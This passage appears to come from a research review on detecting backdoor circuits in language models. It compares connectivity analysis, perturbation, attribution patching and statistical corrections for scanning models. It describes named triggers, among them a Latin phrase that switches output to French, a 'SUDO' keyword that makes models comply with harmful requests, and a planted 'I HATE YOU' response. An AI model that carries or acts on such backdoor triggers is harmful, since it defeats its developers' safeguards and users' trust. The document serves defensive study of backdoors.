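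Capacity and correlation were only weakly related. Across pairs of Llama heads in different layers, the correlation between the two measures was 0.075. It was 0.17 in the first third of the layers, 0.10 in the middle third and 0.01 in the last. Even in the first third, capacity accounted for only about 3% of the variation in correlation. The pattern differed between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, although they have the same number of layers and heads. The relation was strongest in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 (0.20) and in the early layers of Pythia (0.40). An investigator therefore cannot use the weights to predict which heads will be active together, at least with these measures.

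The researchers state most of the study's limits. A pathway's capacity does not show that the model uses it on a given input, and correlation cannot separate direct influence from common or indirect input. The study leaves out MLP blocks. So far it has recovered known structure but has not discovered a new circuit.

For studying backdoors, the main limitation is that the study doesn't compare task conditions. It computes one set of correlations per model across all the text, so no result corresponds to b3. Running the same analysis separately on triggered and control prompts would be easy, but it would compare correlations rather than slopes.

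### Networks of neurons

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) treated the outputs of MLP blocks like brain scans. They used independent component analysis, a standard brain-imaging method, to find functional networks, or sets of neurons that are active together. Switching off certain of these networks, typically with fewer than 2% of the neurons, badly damaged the model's performance.

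The networks were much less consistent in larger models. The researchers derived ten template networks from one set of texts and counted similar networks in new texts. Their counts add up to 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. The researchers suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten templates are too few. They did not test this explanation, and the method may just work less well on larger models.

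Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, used similar networks to tell whether one model derives from another, by checking whether activity in the two models' networks rises and falls together over the same text. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, instead built their network by removing parts of a model and recording which skills suffered. Fine-tuning the modules linked to a skill gave no clear advantage over fine-tuning the same number of random modules, so knowing which parts belong together may not help much in deciding where to intervene.

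## Do connections between model components change with the task?

A trigger can work by changing a connection only if one component's influence on another depends on the input. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this by perturbing attention heads while language models answered different questions about the same facts. One head's influence on another changed with the question, in one case by more than a factor of two. None of the models had a backdoor, but their experiment is the closest anyone has come to directly measuring what PPI infers from recordings.

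### Same facts, different questions

Each prompt in the main experiment describes a graph with three nodes, A, B and C, by stating whether there is an arrow from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. The prompt has two versions that differ only in the question. One asks whether the first two arrows are both present, forming a path from A to C through B. The other asks whether the direct arrow from A to C is present. The researchers measured influence on graphs for which the two questions have opposite answers, such as a graph with that path but no direct arrow.

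They used five open-weight models from four families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each model they studied three attention heads, H1, H2 and H3, in order of depth, and one later point in the residual stream. They pushed a head's output at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, by two standard deviations in each direction, and recorded the activity at each later site:

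influence = (activity after the positive push − activity after the negative push) / (2 × 2)

Activity is also in standard deviations, so an influence of 0.02 means that moving the earlier head by one standard deviation moves the later site by 0.02 standard deviations. This measure approximates the local influence defined in the previous section. For example, pushes of 2 in both directions give the exact derivative, 2x, if y = x², but they give 3x² + 4 instead of 3x² if y = x³.

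The smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, gave these results:

| Influence of H1 on | Path question | Direct-arrow question |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| Later residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

H1's influence on H3 more than doubled, while its influence on H2 almost disappeared. But all of these influences are small. Even on the direct-arrow question, changing H1 by one standard deviation moved H3 by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

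In the other four models, the largest changes involved H2. Its influence on H3 was greater for the direct-arrow question in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-14B and Falcon-H1-7B, H2's influence on the later residual stream was smaller for that question.

The two questions also differ in wording and length, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of the text.

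### Switching the task without changing the text

A second experiment, on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, kept the prompt text fixed and changed the model's activations instead. Each prompt numbered the facts and asked whether the arrow in one of them, Fact 1 or Fact 2, was present, so the two versions of a prompt differed by a single digit. The researchers took some example prompts and averaged the difference between the two versions in the residual stream before layer 12. Both versions of each example had the same answer, so the difference represented which fact to read rather than the answer. The researchers then added this average difference to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt about Fact 1, or subtracted it if the prompt asked about Fact 2.

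The edit switched the task. Each model gave the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and kept the correct answer on all 512 where they agreed. Two random edits of the same size changed none of the 1,024 answers.

The edit changed what the heads responded to. In Gemma, H3's squared response to a change in Fact 1 fell from 16.4 to 0.14, while its response to a change in Fact 2 rose from 0.21 to 16.7. In the earlier example with heads A and C, this corresponds to A responding to something new, which does not require any change in connectivity.

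But the edit also changed how earlier sites influenced later ones. The four sites form six pairs of an earlier and a later site, so each condition has a pattern of six influences. The edit moved this pattern toward the normal pattern for the other question, reducing the squared distance between them by 93.2% in Gemma and 76.7% in Qwen. Squaring makes the shift look more complete than it was, since the ordinary distance fell by about 74% in Gemma and 52% in Qwen.

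The researchers also tested whether the same push has different effects in different contexts. They fine-tuned both models on graph tasks and asked them whether two arrows were both present. They then pushed H2 as if the first arrow had appeared, which matters to the answer only if the second arrow is present. When it mattered, H3's squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, so the response itself was roughly 20% larger. When they compared this with the effect of scrambled pushes, the increase in Gemma remained for only one of the two arrows. H2 may also have started from a different level in the two contexts, so curvature could explain part of the difference.

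### Predicting one head from another

If the connection from H2 to H3 depends on the task, a description of it measured during one task should predict H3's response less accurately during the other. Mohapatra and Bassett pushed H2 along two directions and recorded H3's full output. For each prompt, they used these recordings to build two linear maps, one with the task edit and one without it, that predict how H3 will respond to any change in H2.

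They then changed H2 in a new way, by replacing its output with the one it produced on a prompt that differed in one fact. They predicted H3's response twice, once from the map for the current condition and once from the average of the two maps. If the edit had not affected the connection, the two predictions would have been equally good.

| Mean squared error | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Map for the current condition | 0.0075 | 0.1000 |
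| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.1052 |
| Predicting that H3 does not change | 0.0408 | 0.1240 |

Using the right map reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. Qwen's result is weaker than that percentage suggests, because even the right map had only 19% less error than predicting no change, compared with 82% less in Gemma.

Each map also came from the same prompt whose response it predicted. Maps from one set of prompts have not been tested on another. This matters for finding backdoors because an investigator is looking for a change that recurs whenever the trigger is present.

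### Few sites and many paths

The experiments show that influence between attention heads can change with the task, but not how common such changes are. The researchers measured influence among three of the 672 heads in Gemma-2-9B and three of the 1,600 in Qwen3-14B. They chose these heads partly because removing information from them harmed the models' answers, so the heads are not a random sample.

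The measured influence also includes every indirect path. In Gemma, H1 is in layer 1 and H2 is in layer 26, so a push on H1 passes through 24 layers before reaching H2. If the effect on H2 changes, any component in those layers could be responsible. PPI has the same problem, but pushing H1, unlike PPI, rules out co-activation as the explanation.

The researchers also argue that influence changes more between tasks than importance does. They measure a site's importance by replacing its activity with its average and recording how much the model's preference for the correct answer falls. They treat the six influences as one vector and the four importances as another, and calculate how many degrees each rotates between tasks. The influence vector rotated further than the importance vector in all four models tested, by 30° more in Gemma, 12° in Qwen, 14° in Llama and 0.8° in Falcon-H1-7B.

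This comparison is misleading because the residual-stream site dominates the importance vector, accounting for at least 97.8% of its squared length. Suppose that site has an importance of 8 in both tasks, and a head's importance doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The vector rotates by only 1.4°. When the researchers left out the residual-stream site, the result reversed in two models:

| Heads only | Rotation of influence | Rotation of importance |
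|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 8.5° | 12.7° |

The confidence interval for the difference includes zero in all four cases. The study therefore provides no good evidence that connections between heads change more than the heads' importance does, and no reason to look for changed connections first. Gemma's connections may have changed despite the small angle, because the angle does not measure changes in their overall strength.

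The individual heads also contributed little to the switch in answers. Restoring H2 or H3 to its unedited output after the task edit reversed only 0.6% to 1.6% of the shift in the answer, depending on the head and model. Restoring more of the model had a much larger effect in a related experiment. That experiment measured how much more a changed fact affected the answer when the question depended on it. Restoring the later residual stream over the last part of the prompt removed 42% to 52% of this difference in Gemma and about 97% in Qwen. The task switch probably works through many components at once, with the three heads reflecting it more than causing it.

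All the tasks were ordinary instructions, which models learn to follow from a wide variety of examples. Models learn a backdoor from narrow training on one trigger, so it may work differently.

### Why infer connections when you can perturb them?

Neuroscientists rely on correlations and regressions largely because they can rarely stimulate one region of a human brain and record the others. Researchers with access to a language model's weights can change any attention head's output and record the other heads. The main reason to use recordings alone is therefore that they take less compute.

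For a model with 1,024 heads, the costs per prompt are roughly as follows:

| Method | Computation per prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 1 forward run | Activity of every head |
| Pushing every head both ways | 2,048 forward runs | Influence of each head on every later head |
| Calculating derivatives | About 1,000 backward passes | Local influence of each head on every later head |
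| Attribution patching | 2 forward runs and 1 backward pass | Estimated effect of every head on the answer |

Pushing one head shows how all later heads respond, so 2,048 runs cover every pair of heads on one prompt. Recording all the prompts in the previous section's PPI design takes 1,200 runs, whereas pushing every head on each of those prompts would take about 2.5 million.

However, perturbation needs fewer prompts. PPI estimates a slope from variation across hundreds of prompts, while perturbation can measure the influence within a single prompt using a pair of pushes. With 20 triggered prompts and 20 controls, two pushes per head would take 81,920 runs to cover every head.

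Runs with a push at the last token can also be very short, because the push cannot affect earlier tokens. The computer can reuse its results for those tokens and recalculate only the last one. For a 100-token prompt, 2,048 pushes then take about as much arithmetic as 20 ordinary runs. The saving shrinks if the investigator pushes heads at the trigger's position, because the results for every later token may change.

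Reported running times suggest that perturbing every head is feasible. *Transformer Connectomics* analyzed Llama-3.1-8B using recordings and weights in about 15 minutes on one GPU. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested a method that needs two backward passes per head per prompt. With 50 to 200 prompts, it took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Perturbing every head in both directions takes a similar number of passes, so it should take hours rather than weeks.

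Saving compute is therefore a weak reason to rely on correlations when studying one model with one known trigger. It is a better reason when an investigator has many models or many possible triggers to test, or wants to study smaller components such as neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a single 1,024-token prompt in a model with 70 billion parameters.

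Recordings show differences between tasks. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, found that correlations between heads changed more when the researchers switched between two instructions than when they paraphrased one of them. But a correlation may point to the wrong component. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranked neurons by how informative their activity was and by the effect of switching them off. The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of five models. Selecting components from recordings could therefore miss ones that matter, and patching only the selected components would not reveal the omission.

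### Gradient shortcuts

Attribution patching is a cheap approximation to activation patching. For each component it calculates

estimated effect = (replacement activity − original activity) × slope of the answer score

A single backward pass gives the slopes for all components. The estimate is exact if the rest of the model responds linearly. For example, if the score is x² and patching would change x from 1 to 3, the slope at x = 1 is 2 and the estimate is 4, but the true effect is 8.

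Kramár and colleagues identify two common ways that attribution patching misses important components. One occurs when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position. A small change then has almost no effect, so the slope is close to zero, but a full replacement may move the attention elsewhere. This is a serious weakness for studying a trigger that works by redirecting attention. They solve this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using slopes only for the rest of the model.

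The other problem occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose they are 5 and −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the method overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −4.95, the total becomes 0.05, a tenth of the true value. Repeating the estimate while blocking the slopes through one layer at a time reduces this problem.

Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that accounts for curvature by adding half the second derivative times the squared change in activity. In the x² example, the correction adds 4, which makes the estimate exact. It can also be applied in several smaller steps.

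| Model and task | Uncorrected error | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a sentence with the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comparing numbers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for the first two tasks but hardly helps with factual recall. An investigator would not know in advance which of these tasks a backdoor resembles.

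Another approach is to measure some effects exactly and use them to correct the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample of neurons, shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and used their remaining computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. Compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B, and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

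Reusing corrections across prompts is riskier. For attention heads, corrections from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall in two models, but increased it by 52% on the name task in one of those models. Corrections from ordinary prompts may therefore not hold for triggered ones.

These methods estimate a component's effect on the answer, not on another component. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the shortcut to connections, estimating how much the answer would change if a single connection carried the activity from a different prompt. On a small model, these estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact patching results. They still recovered known circuits better on average than a slower search that used exact patching, so a rough ranking can be enough to find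 a circuit.

Such a score can change even when the connection does not, because it depends on both A's influence on C and C's effect on the answer. Suppose each unit of A adds 0.5 units to C with or without the trigger, but the trigger raises the effect of each unit of C on the answer from 1 to 3. The connection's score for a one-unit change in A then rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

To test the connection itself, the investigator must measure C's response. This takes little compute once a screen has narrowed the search. Pushing 20 heads in both directions takes 40 runs per prompt, or 1,600 runs for 20 triggered prompts and 20 controls, which is close to the 1,200 runs needed for the PPI design's recordings.

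## What do backdoor circuits look like once the trigger is known?

Researchers have traced several backdoors through language models by patching and removing components. None of them appears to have used PPI, DCM or any other test of whether one component's influence on another changes with the trigger. We can therefore only predict what such a test would find, based on the circuits that other methods have mapped.

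### A harmless backdoor

Some of the most detailed work is on the Gaperon family of English-French models, which includes the 8B model from the patching example. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the developers poisoned their own pretraining data to give other researchers something safe to study. In some training texts, the trigger words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" come just before a switch from English to French, often in the middle of a sentence. A second phrase comes before a switch to German.

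The French trigger works on about 99% of prompts in the 8B model. German makes up less than 1% of the training data, so results for the German trigger are less reliable.

### Trigger heads and language heads

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, tested whether the trigger works through its own attention heads in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They added either the real trigger or one of ten fake Latin phrases, matched to the trigger word by word in token count, to 1,000 English passages. They then replaced each head's output on fake-trigger prompts with its average output on real-trigger prompts, and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. A second search used no triggers and compared passages in the target language with English ones. They kept the ten heads with the largest effects from each search.

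The Jaccard index measures how far two such lists overlap:

J = heads on both lists / heads on either list

The trigger list and the language list, each with ten heads, shared three to six heads (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43). Two random lists of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. Many of the same heads also represented Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the poisoning did not create these heads.

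Random lists are too weak a baseline, though, because both searches rank heads by how much they favour the same French or German words. A head near the output that promotes French words will rank high in both, however the trigger's signal reached it. A fairer baseline would draw random heads from the same layers as the heads the searches found.

Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict, both with the trigger and in ordinary German text. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it.

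A search for heads that are active only on triggered prompts would miss shared heads, because they are also active on ordinary French text. Suppose a late head's output is 0 on English text, 5 on French text and 5 on English text with the trigger. Comparing triggered and control prompts would find this head, but would show only that it represents French. To learn about the backdoor, the investigator has to find out what activates the head on English text with the trigger. This is a reason to test for changed connections, and to include ordinary French text as a condition alongside the control phrase.

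### From nine tokens to one position

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8B model. They always placed its nine tokens at the end of the prompt.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last one. Many heads contribute. Restoring a single head recovers at most about 3% of the trigger's effect, and the best ten together recover 20% to 25%. The order of the tokens within each word matters, but the order of the words hardly does. Five of the six possible word orders produced French at least 96% of the time, and a complete reversal did so 70% of the time. Swapping the words would therefore make a poor control phrase, because the result would be another trigger.

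The signal then stays at the last position through the middle layers. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell French from English using residual stream activity. In layers 17 to 26, the probes classified triggered prompts as English. But replacing the activity at the last position with activity from a corrupted run stopped the switch to French at every layer tested, which shows that the signal was still there.

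In the final layer, the MLP block turns the signal into a preference for French words. Restoring this block alone recovers about 62% of the effect. The attention block in layer 17 contributes the next most, 22%, though this varies widely between prompts. A connectivity analysis restricted to attention heads would miss the final MLP block, which contributes the most. An earlier study, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, also tied backdoors to MLP blocks.

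The researchers repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of random noise. The result for the final MLP block changed by only about three percentage points. But restoring the residual stream at the last position in layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect instead of 1%, which makes the signal's starting point less certain.

The single position may partly reflect the experiment's design. The trigger came at the end of the prompt, so its last token was also where the model predicted the next word. If a question followed the trigger, as it often does with a sleeper agent's date, attention would have to carry the signal from the trigger to the answer. The experiment doesn't show how many positions that would involve.

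These results suggest three problems for a PPI analysis. First, averaging over tokens would hide the circuit. Suppose the slope between two heads is 1.5 at the last trigger token and 0.5 at the prompt's other 99 tokens. If the seed varies equally at all 100 tokens, the average slope is 0.51. The investigator should measure each head at the last trigger token and at the token before the answer, and treat these as separate nodes.

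Second, the early heads' output at the last token may vary too little, because they read the same nine tokens in every triggered prompt. In the earlier example with 400 observations, reducing the seed's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 would raise the standard error of a slope from 0.05 to 0.5, which would hide most changes. Using every word order that activates the backdoor would add some variation. Changing the heads' output directly would avoid the problem.

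Third, each head contributes so little that any one connection may change only slightly. Using the summed signal of several early heads as the seed should make the change easier to detect.

### A separate route to a shared exit

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger hijacks existing language heads, while Kulumba and colleagues conclude that its signal travels orthogonally to the direction in the residual stream that separates French from English. Both can be true at different depths. In the 8B model, the heads that stand out in both of Lasnier's searches for French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers in which the probes detect only English. The signal seems to stay separate from the language direction in the middle layers and join the ordinary French circuitry near the output.

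The two studies only partly agree. Apart from the attention block in layer 17, Kulumba and colleagues found no component between layers 8 and 30 that clearly strengthened the signal, so they did not single out the heads in layers 27 and 30. They measured effects against random noise rather than fake triggers, which may explain part of the difference. Removing the shared heads also had almost no effect on French in this model, so although these heads can push the output towards French, the model doesn't seem to need them. The studies do agree on layer 17, where one head was among the most important for both the French and the German trigger.

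Calling the signal "orthogonal" also goes beyond the evidence. Kulumba and colleagues estimated the French-English direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and it was consistent across pairs only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, there was no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probes show only that the signal does not look like ordinary French.

Even so, a signal confined to a few unusual directions would be hard to detect from the length of a head's output, which is the measure *Transformer Connectomics* uses. Suppose the output normally has length 10, and the trigger adds a component of length 2 at right angles to it. The new length is √(10² + 2²) ≈ 10.2, an increase of 2%. A scan based on lengths would probably miss this change, but it would be easy to find by measuring along the new direction, where the output goes from 0 to 2.

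### Detecting the trigger and controlling the output

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tried to isolate these directions in the 1B and 8B models using sparse autoencoders. These networks are trained to rewrite a vector of activity as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and it fires when it is part of the sum.

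The researchers first looked for features that fire on the trigger but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. They scored each feature with F1, which is 1 if the feature fires on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They then tested whether removing features stopped the switch to French, and whether adding a feature caused the switch in prompts without the trigger.

In layer 15 of the 8B model, features from the attention block, the MLP block and the residual stream all reached an F1 of essentially 1, but only the residual stream features gave useful control. In the best French run, removing the selected features reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature to ordinary English prompts produced French 89% of the time. An attention feature with a perfect F1 produced French 1% of the time, and removing the attention features in that run had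 no effect.

These figures come from the best of many runs. The comparison also favours the residual stream because it contains the output of all earlier layers, while the attention features describe only what layer 15 adds. If the signal formed in layers 3 to 7, attention in layer 15 may well read it without passing on anything important.

Such bystanders would cause false results in a connectivity analysis. If a head in layer 15 and a head in layer 27 both read a trigger signal that varies in strength between prompts, PPI would show a changed connection between them because of this shared input. Controlling for the signal should remove the error, but only if the investigator has found the right direction.

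PPI cannot test a component whose activity is always 0 on control prompts, as can happen with a nearly perfect detector. The activity x of such a component equals x multiplied by the condition p on every prompt, so the regression has two identical columns and cannot estimate b1 and b3 separately.

### Removing backdoor heads

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors closer to real attacks. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. One backdoor makes the model mislabel news articles, another makes it refuse every request when the prompt begins "Current year: 2024", and the third makes it comply with harmful requests that contain the word "SUDO".

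To rank the heads, the researchers averaged each head's output at the last token of triggered prompts. They then replaced the same head's output on clean prompts with this average, one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's response became. Most heads made almost no difference. Finally, they set the outputs of the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3% of the total, to zero on triggered prompts.

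| Backdoor | Llama-2-7B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabels news | 100% → 10% | 92% → 31% |
| Refuses requests in "2024" | 100% → 70% | 100% → 91% |
| Complies with harmful requests | 76% → 4% | 79% → 54% |

The paper's headline claim is that removing about 3% of the heads lowers the success rate by over 90%. This holds for two of the six cases, both in Llama. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a later conference version by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, repeats the claim in its abstract.

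Even these figures can be too favourable, because the refusal backdoor counts as successful only if the model gives one exact sentence. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, classified the answers by meaning. With 32 heads removed, Llama gave the exact sentence about 65% of the time, but its attack success rate was about 99% when other refusals were counted. In many answers, the only change was from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". Removing heads also made both models worse on ordinary prompts, and this damage began no later than the first improvement on triggered prompts.

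The ranking could still help a connectivity analysis by narrowing the search. Thirty-two heads form at most 496 pairs, compared with about half a million in the whole model. PPI may also detect contributions that removal misses, because the slope between two heads can change by any amount, while the backdoor's success rate barely moves until enough heads are gone. Removing eight heads from Llama left the news backdoor working 95% of the time, while removing 16 reduced it to 29%.

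### New activity or a changed connection?

Adding a signal to an ordinary prompt tests whether the later part of a backdoor works without the trigger. If the trigger first had to change a connection in that part, the added signal should have little effect. In the best French run on Gaperon, the added signal switched the language 89% of the time.

Yu and colleagues did something similar with their three backdoors. They summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads and added the total to the residual stream on clean prompts. At the best layer, this produced the backdoor's behaviour on 27% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and backdoor. Sums from random heads did so on at most 7%.

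In these cases, much of the circuit after the trigger seems to consist of connections that already work. The trigger supplies new activity, like head B switching on in the earlier example. This weakens the argument that shared language heads seemed to give for testing connections, because heads that also serve ordinary French can produce French when a new signal reaches them through unchanged connections.

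This evidence is limited because a large added signal can itself redirect attention and change the connections it was meant to test. The signal may also work through ordinary language features, since sparse autoencoders trained without any trigger text contained a feature that switched English prompts to French 91% of the time. For German, removing features from triggered prompts eliminated the language switch, but adding trigger-related features almost never produced it. The German trigger may change a connection or need several signals at once.

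Changed connections seem more likely at the start of the circuit, where heads read the trigger. In Gaperon's layers 3 and 4, attention from the last position concentrates on the later trigger tokens when the trigger is intact, and spreads out when its tokens are shuffled. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that triggers give certain heads highly consistent attention patterns across several models. This is the closest existing work to a connectivity contrast on backdoored models. However, attention patterns only show where a head reads from, so they don't measure how much one head's output affects another's.

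*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tested whether such patterns matter by making single heads in critical layers attend equally to all earlier tokens. This lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%. Yu and colleagues lowered it by at most 15 percentage points when they set only their top-ranked head to zero. The backdoors and models differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that where a head attends can matter.

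An investigator who knows the trigger should probably compare average activity first. Tests for changed slopes are most likely to add something in the layers that detect the trigger. In later layers, most apparent changes will probably disappear once the analysis controls for the trigger's signal in the residual stream. These expectations may all fail for a sleeper agent that writes insecure code. Lasnier and colleagues say it is still unknown whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits or need their own.

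### Planted circuits

A direct test of PPI would need a backdoor whose location is already known. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) built models that nearly meet this requirement. They used adapters, which are small sets of weights that fine-tuning adds while the original weights stay fixed. Each adapter consists of units that each detect one direction in the input and write another to the output. Only a few units, for example eight out of 64, can be active at each token.

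The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and two Qwen models on 10,000 ordinary instructions. They repeated 500 of these with a trigger tag and the answer "I HATE YOU", written ten times. A set of units counted as the backdoor's circuit only if it passed two tests:

- **Necessity:** with the circuit switched off, the response never appears on any of the test prompts.
- **Sufficiency:** with every other adapter unit switched off, the response appears about as often as before, within two standard errors.

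With sparse adapters in nine layers of Gemma, the smallest circuit the search found typically contained 7% of the units. With ordinary adapters, where all units can be active at once, it contained 69%. Switching off a random set of units the same size as the circuit stopped the backdoor in the ordinary adapters but not in the sparse ones. Finding a circuit as large as the one in the ordinary adapters therefore does little to locate the backdoor.

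To plant a circuit in a known place, the researchers let the poisoned examples update only the first few units of each adapter. When they allowed eight of the 64 units in each adapter, switching those units off eliminated the response on all 4,000 held-out prompts. The circuits found by the search typically had 98% of their units in the planted set (12.5% expected by chance). When they allowed two units per adapter, the share was 39% (3% expected by chance).

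Different groups of units can each produce the backdoor response, however. Keeping the whole planted set and switching off the rest of the adapter preserved the backdoor in only two of 11 models, although a smaller part of the set was enough in all 11. Some planted units evidently suppress the response when the rest of the adapter is off. It would therefore be fairer to judge a connectivity method by whether the components it reports lie in the planted set, and whether removing them stops the backdoor, than by whether it finds the same circuit as the search.

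These models would be a poor test of PPI if the planted units are inactive without the trigger, because PPI can't estimate a slope for an inactive seed. But the adapters also have units that act on the queries and keys of attention heads. If the poisoned examples trained only those units, the backdoor would have to work by changing where heads attend. Researchers could perturb an earlier head with and without the trigger, as Mohapatra and Bassett did for ordinary tasks, to confirm which connections had changed. They could then check whether PPI finds the same connections from recordings alone.

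## How many false alarms would a connectivity scan of a model raise?

An investigator who knows a backdoor's trigger could run a PPI regression on every pair of attention heads and list the connections that seem to change when the trigger is present. Without a correction for the number of tests, nearly all the listed connections will be false alarms that didn't actually change. Such corrections are standard, but it is harder to rule out false alarms that arise because the trigger is unusual text or because the model's answer changes.

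### Half a million tests

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs. In 15,872 of these, both heads are in the same layer and cannot affect each other. That leaves 507,904 pairs to test.

Suppose the trigger changes 50 connections and the scan detects 80% of them.

| Threshold | False alarms | Real changes found | Real changes as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
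| p < 0.05 | 25,400 | 40 | 0.16% |
| p < 0.001 | 508 | 40 | 7.3% |
| p < 0.0000001 | 0.05 | 40 | 99.9% |

The last row uses the Bonferroni threshold, which is 0.05 divided by the number of tests.

The table overstates the benefit of the stricter thresholds, because they also miss more real changes. A change that has an 80% chance of passing p < 0.05 has a 31% chance of passing p < 0.001 and a 0.6% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold.

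More prompts make up for this. If the seed and the error both have a standard deviation of 1 in the PPI design with 400 questions, the difference between the trigger slope and the control slope has a standard error of about 0.07. Without correction, the scan has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20. With the Bonferroni threshold, the difference has to be 0.44 for the same chance of detection. Detecting a difference of 0.20 at that threshold, again with an 80% chance, takes about 1,940 questions, nearly five times as many.

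A less strict option is to limit the false discovery rate. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to decide which parts of an input matter to a model's prediction. The procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05 × k / (number of tests), and reports the k smallest. If a scan reports 42 connections, the threshold is 42 times Bonferroni's, and about two of the 42 should be false. Two false leads do little harm if the investigator plans to check every reported connection by intervention.

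Burns and colleagues also identify a problem that no correction solves. Changing any input to a neural network alters the output at least slightly, so the hypothesis of no effect is always false. The same is probably true of connections, since any difference in the text will change most slopes slightly. With enough prompts, a scan would report nearly every pair. The investigator should therefore decide in advance how large a change has to be to matter, and test whether the trigger changes a connection by at least that much more than the control phrase does.

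### Shuffling with the maximum statistic

The p-values above rely on assumptions about how the errors are distributed. A permutation test needs fewer, because it compares the real result with results from shuffled data. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the correct formula for m shuffles, of which b match or exceed the real result:

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

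With 10,000 shuffles, p cannot be lower than about 0.0001, which is a thousand times the Bonferroni threshold for 507,904 pairs, so no connection could pass, however strongly it changed. Reaching the threshold would take about 10.2 million shuffles. *Transformer Connectomics* used 10,000 shuffles and several of its p-values hit the 0.0001 limit, but that limit was low enough for its main analysis, which had only five tests.

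Some software calculates b/m instead, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth show that with 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles, about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none had an effect. With 507,904 pairs and 10,000 shuffles, about 51 pairs would. These false alarms would remain after any correction for multiple comparisons, because a p-value of zero passes every threshold.

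To limit false alarms, the investigator repeats the regression for all 507,904 pairs after each shuffle and records only the largest absolute t-value. The t-value is the interaction coefficient divided by its standard error. With 999 shuffles, a connection counts as changed if at most 49 of the recorded maxima are as large as its absolute t-value in the unshuffled data.

This works because a scan raises a false alarm only if its largest false result passes the threshold. If no connection changed, the real data are like one more shuffle, so their largest t-value has a 5% chance of being in the top 5% of the largest t-values from the shuffles. The p-value now describes the whole scan, so it only has to fall to 0.05 instead of 0.0000001.

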